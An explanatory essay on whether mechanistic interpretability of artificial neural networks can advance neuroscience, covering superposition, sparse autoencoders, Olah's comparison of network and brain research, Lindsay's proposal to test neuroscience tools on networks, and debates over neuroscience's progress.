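# Whether understanding artificial neural networks can advance neuroscience

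## How researchers study artificial networks and brains

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple calculating elements joined by adjustable connections. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts the connections a little at a time until the network produces good outputs, for example when recognising a face or completing a sentence. Because engineers do not write the rules the network follows, they often do not know why it works. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains. They can watch an animal recognise a face, and they know that nerve cells in its brain make this possible, but they are still trying to explain how.

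Interpretability is the study of how a trained artificial network produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their connections. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for success in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. By this standard, people understand a network's decision-making when they can use what they know of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

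### Units, weights and activations

A network's calculations are done by units, which machine-learning papers usually call neurons, though they only loosely resemble the biological cells. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation. For example, if a ReLU unit with no bias receives 2 and 3 through weights of 1 and −0.5, the sum and the activation are both 0.5. If training changes the second weight to −1, the sum falls to −1 and the activation becomes 0.

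A unit in an artificial network corresponds roughly to a neuron in a brain, and a weight to the strength of a synapse, the junction through which one neuron excites or inhibits another. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, and the rate of these pulses corresponds to the unit's activation. The comparison leaves out much, including the timing of the pulses and the chemistry of the cell.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Chris Olah, who studies artificial networks, pointed out in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that even with a complete connectome, neuroscientists would not know whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network has all of its weights, which specify both.

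### Features and circuits

Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals simple shapes. Many neurons fired strongly for an edge or bar at one angle and hardly at all for other angles. Hubel and Wiesel then proposed how connections from earlier cells could produce this preference. Interpretability researchers later adopted the same pattern of explanation, in which they find what a part of an artificial network responds to and then work out how its inputs produce that response.

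A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved line or a dog's ear. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. They rejected "a property that humans understand" because a network might represent something real that nobody has yet understood, for example in protein chemistry.

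A circuit is a set of connected units, features or neurons that carries out one computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, made the word the name of a research programme in their essay *Zoom In*. They proposed to treat single units, and even single weights, as worth thousands of hours of study, as a biologist might treat cells. They made three claims, which they called deliberately speculative: networks consist of features people can understand, weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

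Their leading example came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Certain units in an early layer detect curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each for a particular orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one of these units, its activation faded and the unit for the next orientation became active. When they examined the weights, they found that each curve unit receives strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, and that these weights are laid out along the shape of the curve. Detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the unit. As a last check, the researchers rebuilt such a circuit from their hypothesis by setting all its weights by hand, which neuroscientists cannot do with a piece of cortex. Their version behaved much like the trained one.

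The third claim matters most for the study of brains, but it had the weakest support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several vision networks and called this evidence anecdotal. They suggested that if the claim held broadly, biological networks might learn similar features too, and researchers could use features found in artificial networks to predict what they would find in brains. Experiments on mouse visual cortex have since provided evidence relevant to that suggestion.

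### Superposition

Many units respond to several seemingly unrelated features, and researchers call these units polysemantic. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no property that the three share. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of dopamine neurons that encode both the value and the salience of a stimulus. Polysemantic units make circuits hard to interpret because, if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

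A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. The idea is that a feature does not need its own unit. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, and a feature can correspond to a direction in the space of such vectors, meaning a fixed pattern across many units.

A small case shows how this works. Take two units and three features, A, B and C, each of which is either absent (0) or present (1). Give the features three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). In the notation of the toy models, with the biases left at zero,

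$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h)$$

Here $x$ lists which features are present, the columns of $W$ are the three directions, $h$ holds the activations of the two units (which can be negative in this model), and $x'$ is the estimate of $x$ recovered from $h$.

| Features present | Activations of the two units | Read back as A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
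| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. The other two directions pick up a false signal of −0.5, which the ReLU removes. When two features are active, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Researchers call this interference. The first unit is also polysemantic, since all three features change its activation.

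Whether the shared arrangement reduces error depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The average squared error is then about 0.017 for the shared arrangement, compared with 0.1 if A and B each had their own unit and C went unrecorded. If each feature is present in 90% of inputs, the shared arrangement has the larger error, about 2.3 compared with 0.9.

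Networks learn such arrangements on their own during training. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Larger layers can fit far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers wrote that it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks.

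### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features in superposition, researchers have to find the features' directions without knowing them in advance. Many use a method that descends from a model of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a code that could describe small patches of natural photographs accurately using only a few elements for each patch. Their program learned a set of patterns and rebuilt every patch as a weighted sum of them, with a penalty for using many at once. These patterns looked like short edges at various angles, much like the stimuli that Hubel and Wiesel's neurons responded to most strongly. The technique became known as sparse coding, and it offered a reason why a visual system might have such cells.

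Put a network's activations in place of the photographs and the basic mathematics stays the same, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, observes. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to two small language models, encoding, decoding and loss are

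$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = M^{\top}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the vector of activations from one layer of the network under study.
- $M$ is a learned matrix with more rows than $x$ has entries. Each row, $f_i$, is the direction of one feature, and the researchers fix its length at 1.
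- $b$ is a learned vector of biases, which set how strong a signal must be before a feature counts as present.
- $c$ lists how strongly each feature is present. Most of its entries should be zero.
- $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from those features.
- $L$ is the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Its first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. Its second is the sum of the entries of $c$, multiplied by $\alpha$, a number the researchers choose to set the price of using features.

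Fixing the length of the rows prevents the autoencoder from using longer rows and smaller entries in $c$ to lower the penalty for the same reconstruction. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of every feature it finds. For a single feature whose true strength is $a$, the loss is smallest at $c = a - \alpha/2$. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists later designs that replace the penalty, for instance with a rule that keeps only a set number of the strongest features. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably distinguish features that always occur together, so replacing the penalty does not help with them.

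In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied a closely related design to a layer of 512 units in a small language model. One unit responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their main analysis instead described the layer with 4,096 features, and they argued that the typical feature was interpretable. They left open whether the network is really composed of such features or they are only a convenient description after the fact.

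### The experimental tools

Most experiments on networks have a counterpart in the laboratory.

| Purpose | In brains | In artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| See how a part responds | Electrodes or imaging, for a limited sample of neurons | Activation recording, for every unit and any input |
| See how the response varies with one property | Tuning curve | Tuning curve, from computer-made inputs |
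| Remove a part | Lesion, or silencing by optogenetics | Ablation |
| Impose activity on a part | Electrical or optogenetic stimulation | Setting activations by hand, activation patching |
| Find what drives a part most | Trying many stimuli, or searching with a model of the neuron | Feature visualisation |

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of a stimulus, such as the angle of an edge. Olah and colleagues took this method directly from visual neuroscience, and they credit the vision scientist Brian Wandell with pressing them on it.

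Recording shows only that activity and stimulus go together, so researchers in both fields also intervene. In brains, they study lesions, which are damage to tissue from injury or surgery, by looking for what the person or animal can no longer do. Optogenetics is gentler and reversible. Researchers alter the genes of chosen neurons to make them sensitive to light, then switch them on or off with a lamp or laser. The counterpart in an artificial network is ablation, which switches off a unit or feature while the rest runs as before. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was that the model became less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". Such results often support a claim of localisation, which is that a particular part of a system is responsible for a particular function.

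Activation patching replaces activity instead of removing it. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They also ran it on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place and saved the feature strengths. Then they ran the first sentence again and, for a chosen set of features, changed the activations from $x$ to

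$$x' = x + \sum_j (\bar{c}_j - c_j) f_j$$

where $\bar{c}_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the Vanessa sentence and $c_j$ its strength in the original. If the predictions move towards those for the Vanessa sentence, the chosen features carry information about who receives the snack. Patching a few features from the sparse autoencoder moved the predictions further than patching as many directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical way to break up data.

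Feature visualisation finds the input that a part of a network responds to most, without relying on a stock of examples. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure for images. A program starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the chosen unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats. Photographs that activate a unit may share irrelevant features, whereas features appear in the optimised picture because they raised the activation. Without constraints, however, the procedure produces meaningless high-frequency patterns. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking images, but stronger constraints make it harder to tell which features came from the unit. A single picture can also mislead. One unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set of generated pictures, checked against photographs,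 suggested that it responded to fur texture. A spoon of similar colour and texture also activated it.

Nobody can calculate how each pixel of an image affects a living neuron's response. Some neuroscientists instead train a digital twin, an artificial network that predicts the responses of recorded neurons, and use it to optimise images. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah doubted that this method identifies causes as well as direct calculation does in an artificial network, because part of an image may excite the twin without affecting the neuron.

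### The question and the three views

Researchers who study artificial networks borrowed tuning curves and sparse coding from neuroscience. How far findings, methods or warnings from artificial networks can advance neuroscience in return is an open question. Some researchers expect that they will, because networks are far easier to examine than brains and may have arrived at some of the same solutions. Others expect interpretability to stall, as they believe neuroscience has, producing ever more detailed recordings but little explanation of how the whole system works. A third group doubts that networks work enough like brains for even a complete account of a network to explain a brain.

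## The case that networks are the easier place to learn

The hope that artificial networks can teach neuroscientists something starts from a practical comparison. In March 2021 Olah published *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, which lists six advantages he had over neuroscientists. He wrote that he knew hardly anything about neuroscience, and he was not offering to help it. He wanted researchers in his own field to exploit their advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", since brilliant neuroscientists had only begun to understand the brain after decades of work. Olah and several others later concluded that neuroscience itself would gain.

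### Olah's six advantages and the instruments of neuroscience

Neuroscientists can now measure far more than they could a decade ago. The table shows roughly how much two leading methods and two leading datasets cover.

| Method or dataset | What it gives | Scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels probes | Electrical pulses of single neurons | 384 channels per standard probe, usually a few hundred neurons | Only neurons close to the probe |
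| Two-photon imaging | Light from neurons that glow when active | Up to about 1 million neurons in mouse cortex | Too slow, at that scale, to separate single pulses |
| MICrONS (2025) | Wiring and activity from one mouse | About 75,000 neurons recorded; 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses mapped | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Adult fly connectome (2024) | Wiring of a whole brain | About 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses | No activity from the same fly |

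Olah put complete recording first on his list. He can record how every unit in a network responds to millions of images, without noise, and the units will be unchanged the next day. Neuroscientists can usually record only a sample of an animal's neurons. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a group of collaborating labs, pooled Neuropixels recordings of about 620,000 neurons from 139 mice. A single mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, so the labs recorded only a small fraction of them in any one animal. Small, transparent animals are an exception. Lilach Avitan of the Hebrew University, whose work appears in the Kempner Institute's *Speaker Abstracts*, images the whole brain of zebrafish at single-cell resolution. She found a pattern of activity that emerges seconds before one fish approaches another.

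Another advantage is that Olah has a network's exact weights as well as its wiring, while researchers working from a connectome have to estimate the equivalent. Programs can estimate from electron-microscope images which chemical messenger a fly's neuron releases, which usually indicates whether it excites or inhibits, and the size of a synapse is a rough guide to its strength. Olah's remark that a connectome would not even show which connections excite and which inhibit is therefore now too pessimistic. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, judged that researchers have far more access to networks than experimenters have even to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons.

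Olah also has fewer different parts to study. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in an image, so the curve detector for the top left corner is a copy of the one for the bottom right, and a researcher only has to understand one of them. Olah estimated that this sharing cuts the number of distinct units in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. He compared about 150 million neurons in human V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, with about 1,000 units in InceptionV1's early vision, generously defined. One team can study 1,000 units individually. The whole human brain has 85 or 86 billion neurons, according to Sean Carroll's introduction to the Mindscape Podcast episode *Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*.

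The V1 comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because Olah counted individual cells in V1 but distinct kinds of unit in the network. Neurons that prefer the same angle also recur across V1's map of the visual field, so counting kinds of neuron would narrow the gap. Some gap would remain, because two such neurons never have identical connections, whereas copies of a unit in a network do.

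This advantage has also shrunk as interpretability researchers have moved from vision to language. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reported that the company had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. A person looking at one feature a minute, day and night, would need 57 years to get through 30 million. Anthropic therefore uses AI to label many of them. Olah has said he is a little suspicious of this, partly because he wants humans to do the understanding.

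The fourth advantage is feature visualisation, which helps researchers separate what drives a unit from what merely tends to occur alongside it, even when they have not thought of the right explanation to test. Neuroscientists have to use a digital twin for this, which Olah trusted less, but they can test the twin's images on the animal. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues did so with mice, and the neurons responded more strongly to the images made for them than to control images. This shows that the images as a whole drive the neurons, but further experiments would be needed to establish which parts of each image are necessary.

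Interventions are easier in networks as well. Olah cited a group that removed trees and windows from computer-generated pictures by switching off units, and another that stopped a game-playing program from detecting one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Researchers can also edit single connections in a network and then undo the change. Neuroscientists can now use patterned laser light to activate tens of individually chosen neurons in a mouse, but they cannot rewrite a chosen set of synapses and then restore them. Lindsay adds that experimenters can intervene while a network is still training, which is a little like controlling every detail of an animal's upbringing.

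Finally, researchers can all study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and he once recognised by eye the units that a colleague at another institution had used in a network posted on Twitter. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron is usually the only person who will ever study it. Public datasets have partly changed this. The MICrONS team recorded activity in the visual cortex of a mouse watching films, then cut the tissue into thin slices and mapped its wiring. Researchers anywhere can now look up the same neuron, but they can't test how it responds to a new film because the mouse is dead.

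Olah also mentioned that his experiments harm no animals and need no ethics board approval, though he thought it worth asking whether networks might someday deserve moral consideration themselves.

### From easier access to a claim about brains

In a November 2024 interview in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah repeated his list of advantages but said the work is still "really hard". He reasoned that if it is this hard with those advantages, it must be nearly impossible under the constraints of neuroscience. He suggested that some neuroscientists might like to work on the easier problem first and return to brains once they had solved it.

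Amodei made a similar appeal the following spring, urging neuroscientists in particular to consider interpretability because data on artificial networks are much easier to collect and some of the conclusions "can be applied back to neuroscience". He gave no example of such a conclusion. The remark is weak evidence on its own, because it comes in a passage about recruiting scientists to interpretability that ends with an invitation to join Anthropic's team.

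Grace Lindsay's support counts for more because she comes from neuroscience. At a workshop at New York University in March 2023, she proposed merging the study of brains and networks into one field called "neural systems understanding". According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, she told the audience that neuroscience would benefit the most. She had once assumed that people who built artificial neural systems would come to neuroscientists for help. But she thought neuroscience was falling short after more than 100 years. Others have cited the same complaint as a reason to expect interpretability to stall.

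In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues, including Lindsay, described what such a joint effort might look like. They set both fields the same challenge of explaining how mechanisms spread over many neurons or units produce complex thought and behaviour. They sorted the available tools by vision scientist David Marr's three levels: what a system computes, by what procedure, and in what physical parts. They argued that each level needs its own tools, so full access to the physical parts does not by itself reveal what the system computes or the procedure it uses.

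Olah then took the argument to neuroscientists in a keynote at Cosyne 2026, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon with 1,366 attendees. He asked that the talk not go online, so the public record comes from one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), which relies on notes taken in a dark auditorium. According to this account, Olah asked the audience several times to help him understand language models. He argued that language models, like brains, have neurons in a sense, and that they are easier to study. He added that if researchers cannot figure out language models, they probably cannot figure out the brain either.

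The talk apparently did not go over well. The audience applauded an openly antagonistic question, and people posted memes about the talk in the conference chat. The attendee accepted both of Olah's technical points and thought that research on language models was at least a good source of clues for neuroscience, but also thought Olah had misjudged the audience. A decade ago, people who wanted to understand intelligence and people who wanted to understand animals both went into neuroscience. Many of the first group have since left for AI, which has far more money, and those who remain tend to want to know how a mouse or a worm works. Olah's argument gives them a reason to study language models only if the results eventually help them understand those animals.

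Put as premises, the argument needs three things to be true:

1. Researchers have fuller access to artificial networks than to brains.
2. Fuller access brings understanding.
3. What researchers come to understand about networks helps them understand brains.

The claim about access is hard to dispute. New instruments have narrowed the gap since 2021, but data from a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex are still far from a complete copy that anyone can run again.

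It is much less certain that access leads to understanding, as Lindsay's own paper cautions. When neuroscientists cannot explain a result, they often point to something they did not measure, such as input from another brain region or a change in the animal's state. Researchers who study artificial networks cannot do this, because they can measure the whole network. If they still cannot explain a result, Lindsay wrote, then recording technology "was never the only bottleneck", and the tools of analysis may be lacking too. There are already signs of this in neuroscience. In a 2024 podcast transcript from The Transmitter, Paul Middlebrooks introduced a researcher known for recording thousands of neurons at once and said that the field was "still grappling with what to do with all these neurons".

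Olah's conditional, that failure on networks would predict failure on brains, could be true even if access never brings understanding. Lindsay made the related point that people who expect nobody will ever find a simple description of a trained network have to explain what makes the brain different. But Olah's conditional holds only if brains are at least as hard to understand as networks in every respect that matters. Even if it is true, success with networks might not carry over to brains.

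### Findings, methods and warnings

The claim that understanding transfers from artificial networks to brains can mean three things. Researchers might transfer findings, which are facts about how a network works that suggest how a brain works. They might transfer methods for analysing a neural system. Or they might transfer warnings that a method or assumption is misleading. Each kind of transfer requires a different degree of similarity between networks and brains.

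Findings are the hardest thing to carry over from networks to neuroscience, because a circuit in a network is evidence about the brain only if both solve the problem in much the same way. Olah had earlier claimed that similar features form in different networks. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he also compared networks with brains. He noted that some simple visual features match results from neuroscience, and that his team had found multimodal units, which respond in a way previously seen only in humans. These examples suggest a likeness, but neuroscientists had made each discovery first. For neuroscience to gain, researchers would have to find something in a network first and then use it to find the same thing in a brain.

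Methods can transfer under much weaker conditions, because the network only has to produce data that fit the assumptions built into the tool. Lindsay compares this to studying two species of animal that perform the same task. A good tool should reveal something about each, and may reveal that they do it differently. She proposes using networks to test neuroscience's standard tools. Researchers apply a tool to a trained network, form a hypothesis about how the network works, and run the experiment that would best test it, which is often impossible in an animal. The result shows whether the tool gave them real insight or just a plausible story.

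Developers normally test a tool on artificial data with a known answer, but Lindsay sees an advantage in testing it on a network whose workings nobody knows. People who know the answer can steer towards it without noticing, and the data they construct tend to contain the sort of simple mechanism they already expected. A tool that uncovers a mechanism nobody had thought of has passed a harder test. I'd add that a tool that works on every unit of a network may still fail in the laboratory, where recordings are noisy and may cover only the few hundred cells around a probe.

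Of the things neuroscientists can learn from networks, warnings about their own assumptions depend least on how closely networks resemble brains. For decades neuroscientists have treated a neuron's tuning as a guide to its function. If a cell fires strongly for faces, they tend to assume that it helps the animal recognise faces. Lindsay and her colleagues examined this assumption in a network trained on images. The Transmitter reports that they found units that responded only to certain objects, but tracing how information flowed through the network showed that these units had nothing to do with its overall ability to identify things. Other groups have found that strong selectivity in single units can even accompany worse performance. Lindsay thinks the emphasis on tuning is partly left over from the years when neuroscientists could record only one neuron at a time.

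Similar doubts have arisen about using ablation or silencing to infer where a function is located. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites work on networks in which such a procedure linked a function to the wrong part. Editing weights outside the part the procedure identified can also change a network's output in a specific way.

Results like these show that inferences from tuning or silencing can fail even when the data are complete and free of noise, so a neuroscientist who relies on them needs some further reason to trust them in the brain. The results do not prove that these methods mislead people about brains, since selective neurons could matter to a monkey even though selective units did not matter to Lindsay's network. Still, the case for studying networks is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, because someone who thinks that brains and networks have almost nothing in common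 can reject every proposed finding and still have reason to take the warnings seriously.

### Whether brains are easier in some respects

*The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt the assumption so far that brains are harder to understand than networks. In its thought experiment, an alien hands over a collection of AI systems that work a bit like neural networks. Nobody can pause, copy or rerun them. Investigators have only 1960s technology and may insert at most ten electrodes into each system, and every electrode is much larger than the circuits around it. Most people who know how slowly interpretability has advanced would expect such a project to get nowhere.

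Yet James Olds and Peter Milner were in roughly this position when they discovered in 1953 that an electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963, and according to the essay the effect has appeared in every vertebrate tested. The essay proposes several reasons why brains might be easier to read than networks of similar size. Their regions are specialised, and roughly the same region does the same job in different individuals. Their neurons are sparsely connected, which may force brains to keep each representation in one place. And because activity uses energy, evolution would have favoured compact computations.

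The essay also concedes that the brain results may be less impressive than they look, because of publication bias and overselling, and that neuroscientists have put in more work. Its purpose was to encourage people to build networks that are easier to interpret, not to return to studying brains. Still, the objection exposes a weakness in Olah's conditional, because if brains are easier to understand in some important way, failure on networks would be weaker evidence about brains.

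How much specialised regions help depends on what counts as understanding. Olds and Milner learned where to put the electrode, but not how the cells there compute the value of a reward or how the rest of the brain uses the result. One commenter on the essay distinguished between collecting clues about what a system is doing and fully understanding how it does it. Specialised regions help a great deal with collecting clues, but inside a region a neuroscientist still faces a large number of connected cells, most of them unrecorded.

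Networks can also be more differentiated than the objection implies. Katharina Dobs, a psychologist at Justus Liebig University Giessen, and her team trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities, and it developed specialised parts that nobody had designed. The Transmitter reports that disabling some units impaired its recognition of only faces or only objects, while damaging an early layer impaired both equally.

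The objection is stronger when it comes to stability across individuals. The substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, sits in the same place in virtually everyone, so a result from one patient is a good guide to the next. Anyone can check that unit 447 in layer 4c of Olah's shared copy of InceptionV1 detects cars, but if somebody trains the same design again from a different random start, unit 447 may do something else. Researchers then have to search for the car detector again, and they can count on finding one only if similar features form in different networks.

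## The case that interpretability will stall as neuroscience is said to have

In his invitation to neuroscientists, Olah assumes that research on networks will make progress. People who doubt this often point to neuroscience, where decades of work with improving instruments have not produced an account of how a brain thinks. They claim that neuroscience has stagnated and predict that interpretability will stagnate for the same reasons. Even if they are right about neuroscience, whether the prediction follows depends on what held the field back. If neuroscientists can observe too little of the brain, interpretability researchers don't share that problem, because they have complete access to the networks they study. But if neuroscientists lack ideas about what to look for, or if brains have no explanation short enough for a person to follow, complete access to a network may not help much.

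### More neurons and few new treatments

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording counted the neurons recorded simultaneously in each of 56 studies from five decades, and found that the number had doubled about every seven years. At that pace, a lab that could record 100 neurons in 2011 would need about 90 years to reach a million and about two centuries to reach every neuron in a human brain. Imaging, which tracks neural activity more slowly than electrodes do, reached a million neurons in mouse cortex by 2021. Anne Urai and colleagues updated the count in 2022 and argued that recordings this large require new ideas about how neural activity relates to behaviour.

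The French neurophysiologist Yves Frégnac had made a harsher version of this complaint in *Science* in 2017. He contrasted accelerating technology with a relative lack of progress in concepts and theory, and feared that large data-gathering projects were creating a scientific bubble. Unlike the growth in recordings, the lack of progress in understanding is Frégnac's judgement, because there is no agreed way to measure it. Other neuroscientists share this judgement. When Grace Lindsay said her field was falling short, she was referring partly to its lack of a general theory of the brain, and The Transmitter (2024) reports that the psychologist Russell Poldrack wants a shift from data towards theory.

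*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), by the Johns Hopkins University neurologist John Krakauer and four colleagues, criticises experimenters who switch some neurons off, see an animal's behaviour change, and treat the result as an explanation. Krakauer and his colleagues argued that this shows which neurons the behaviour depends on, but not what those neurons compute. They wanted researchers to study the behaviour carefully first, to learn what the brain has to achieve. One of their examples is an earlier experiment on why people with Parkinson's disease move slowly. Patients could reach for a target as fast and as accurately as healthy people, but they needed more attempts to produce the required number of fast movements. This suggested that their brains gave too much weight to effort, which is a much more specific thing for a physiologist to look for than "slowness". Other researchers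 have cited the paper for the point that neuroscientists often cannot tell how a system computes from the responses of its single neurons.

In her book *Elusive Cures* (2025), Nicole Rust, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, instead measured progress by new treatments, and asked why so much brain research has produced so few for brain disorders. Many psychiatric drugs still descend from accidental discoveries made around the 1950s. Rust thinks researchers have too often pictured a disorder as a row of dominoes, where they need to find the first one that fell and stand it up again. Brains are full of feedback, so a change in one place causes changes elsewhere, and she argues that treating a brain is more like trying to control a complex system such as the weather.

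Migraine drugs are one exception. Researchers found that levels of a small protein called CGRP rise during migraine attacks, and from 2018 doctors could prescribe drugs designed to block it. A schizophrenia drug that US regulators approved in 2024 fits Rust's account better. It was the first in decades that does not work by directly blocking dopamine receptors, but its main ingredient was tested for Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s, and doctors noticed during those trials that it also reduced psychotic symptoms. A lack of treatments is also an indirect measure of understanding, because a drug can fail for reasons such as side effects that have little to do with how well anyone understands the brain.

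### The Human Brain Project

Sceptics of interpretability most readily cite the failure of the Human Brain Project. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union launched the project in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion. A year later, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott it after its managers sidelined researchers who studied thought and behaviour. Peter Dayan, then at University College London, called the simulation goal "radically premature". Mediators then forced a change of leadership, and the project shifted towards building shared tools. By its end in 2023, it had cost about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers with brain-inspired chips, a data platform and personalised models for planning epilepsy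 surgery, but no working simulation of a human brain.

In the 2022 forum essay *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter S. Park treated the project as a warning to Anthropic, which was planning to study large models circuit by circuit. He put the project's cost at $1.6 billion, well above the final figure, and blamed its failure on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run.

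The project is poor evidence for this. Markram's teams lacked most of the wiring and cell measurements that a faithful simulation would need, so they never learned whether such a simulation would predict anything. One commenter on Park's essay, who had worked in neuroscience, thought the failure might just reflect ordinary mismanagement and hype. The comparison is also weak because interpretability researchers start with what Markram was trying to build, a working copy of the system with every parameter known. Had he succeeded, neuroscientists would still have had to explain the copy.

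### What neuroscience has explained

Neuroscientists do have some good explanations. In the early 1950s Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed how a neuron produces an electrical pulse, as sodium rushes into the cell and potassium then flows out more slowly. Their equations have four variables. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* cites their theory as one short enough for people to run in their heads, and suggests that being able to do so makes people feel they understand it.

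Another example in the same essay is the ring attractor, a theory of how an animal keeps track of which way it is facing. Some neurons in rats fire only when the animal's head points in one particular direction. In the 1990s theorists proposed that these neurons are connected as if they sat on a ring, with each one exciting its neighbours and inhibiting those further away. A common form of the model is

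$$\tau \frac{du_i}{dt} = -u_i + \sum_j w(\theta_i - \theta_j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j) + I$$

where $u_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ is driven, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i)$ is its firing rate, $\theta_i$ is the direction it prefers, $\tau$ sets how slowly it responds, $I$ is a constant background input, and $w$ is the strength of a connection. With suitable strengths, the activity settles into a single bump somewhere on the ring. Because $w$ depends only on the difference between two directions, the bump is equally stable at every position, so it can stay where it is in the dark and act as a memory of the animal's heading. Other neurons become active when the animal turns and push the bump round in the same direction.

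In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded activity in a fruit fly's compass neurons, which form a physical ring. A single bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, and it persisted in darkness. Two years later Jayaraman's group used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump disappeared, as expected if the ring can hold only one. The fly's connectome later showed that the neurons active during turns connect to the ring at an offset, which they need to push the bump. Theorists had worked out the main idea behind this circuit about 20 years before anyone could see its wiring.

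However, the fly's compass has only a few dozen main neurons, and its function is easy to state. Neuroscientists have settled much less about the visual system, despite studying it intensively since Hubel and Wiesel. The Transmitter's *The big picture*, a series of open questions for researchers, still describes the link between the activity of visual neurons and what an animal perceives as a "lingering mystery".

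Researchers have made faster progress at predicting than at explaining. In 2021 a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) decoded the attempted speech of a paralysed man from electrodes on his brain. The system had a 50-word vocabulary and decoded about a quarter of words wrongly. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported a system with a 125,000-word vocabulary and an error rate of about 2.5%, for a man with motor neurone disease. Both teams relied on decades of work on which parts of the cortex control the mouth and throat, but their decoders are trained networks, which can work without anyone knowing how the cortex composes a sentence. In September 2026 UCSF's *Brain Activity Can Predict a Risky Decision Before It's Made* reported that researchers could predict people's choices in a video game about risk and reward from a contest between two neighbouring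 brain areas. Locating that contest is progress, but it doesn't explain how each area weighs the risk.

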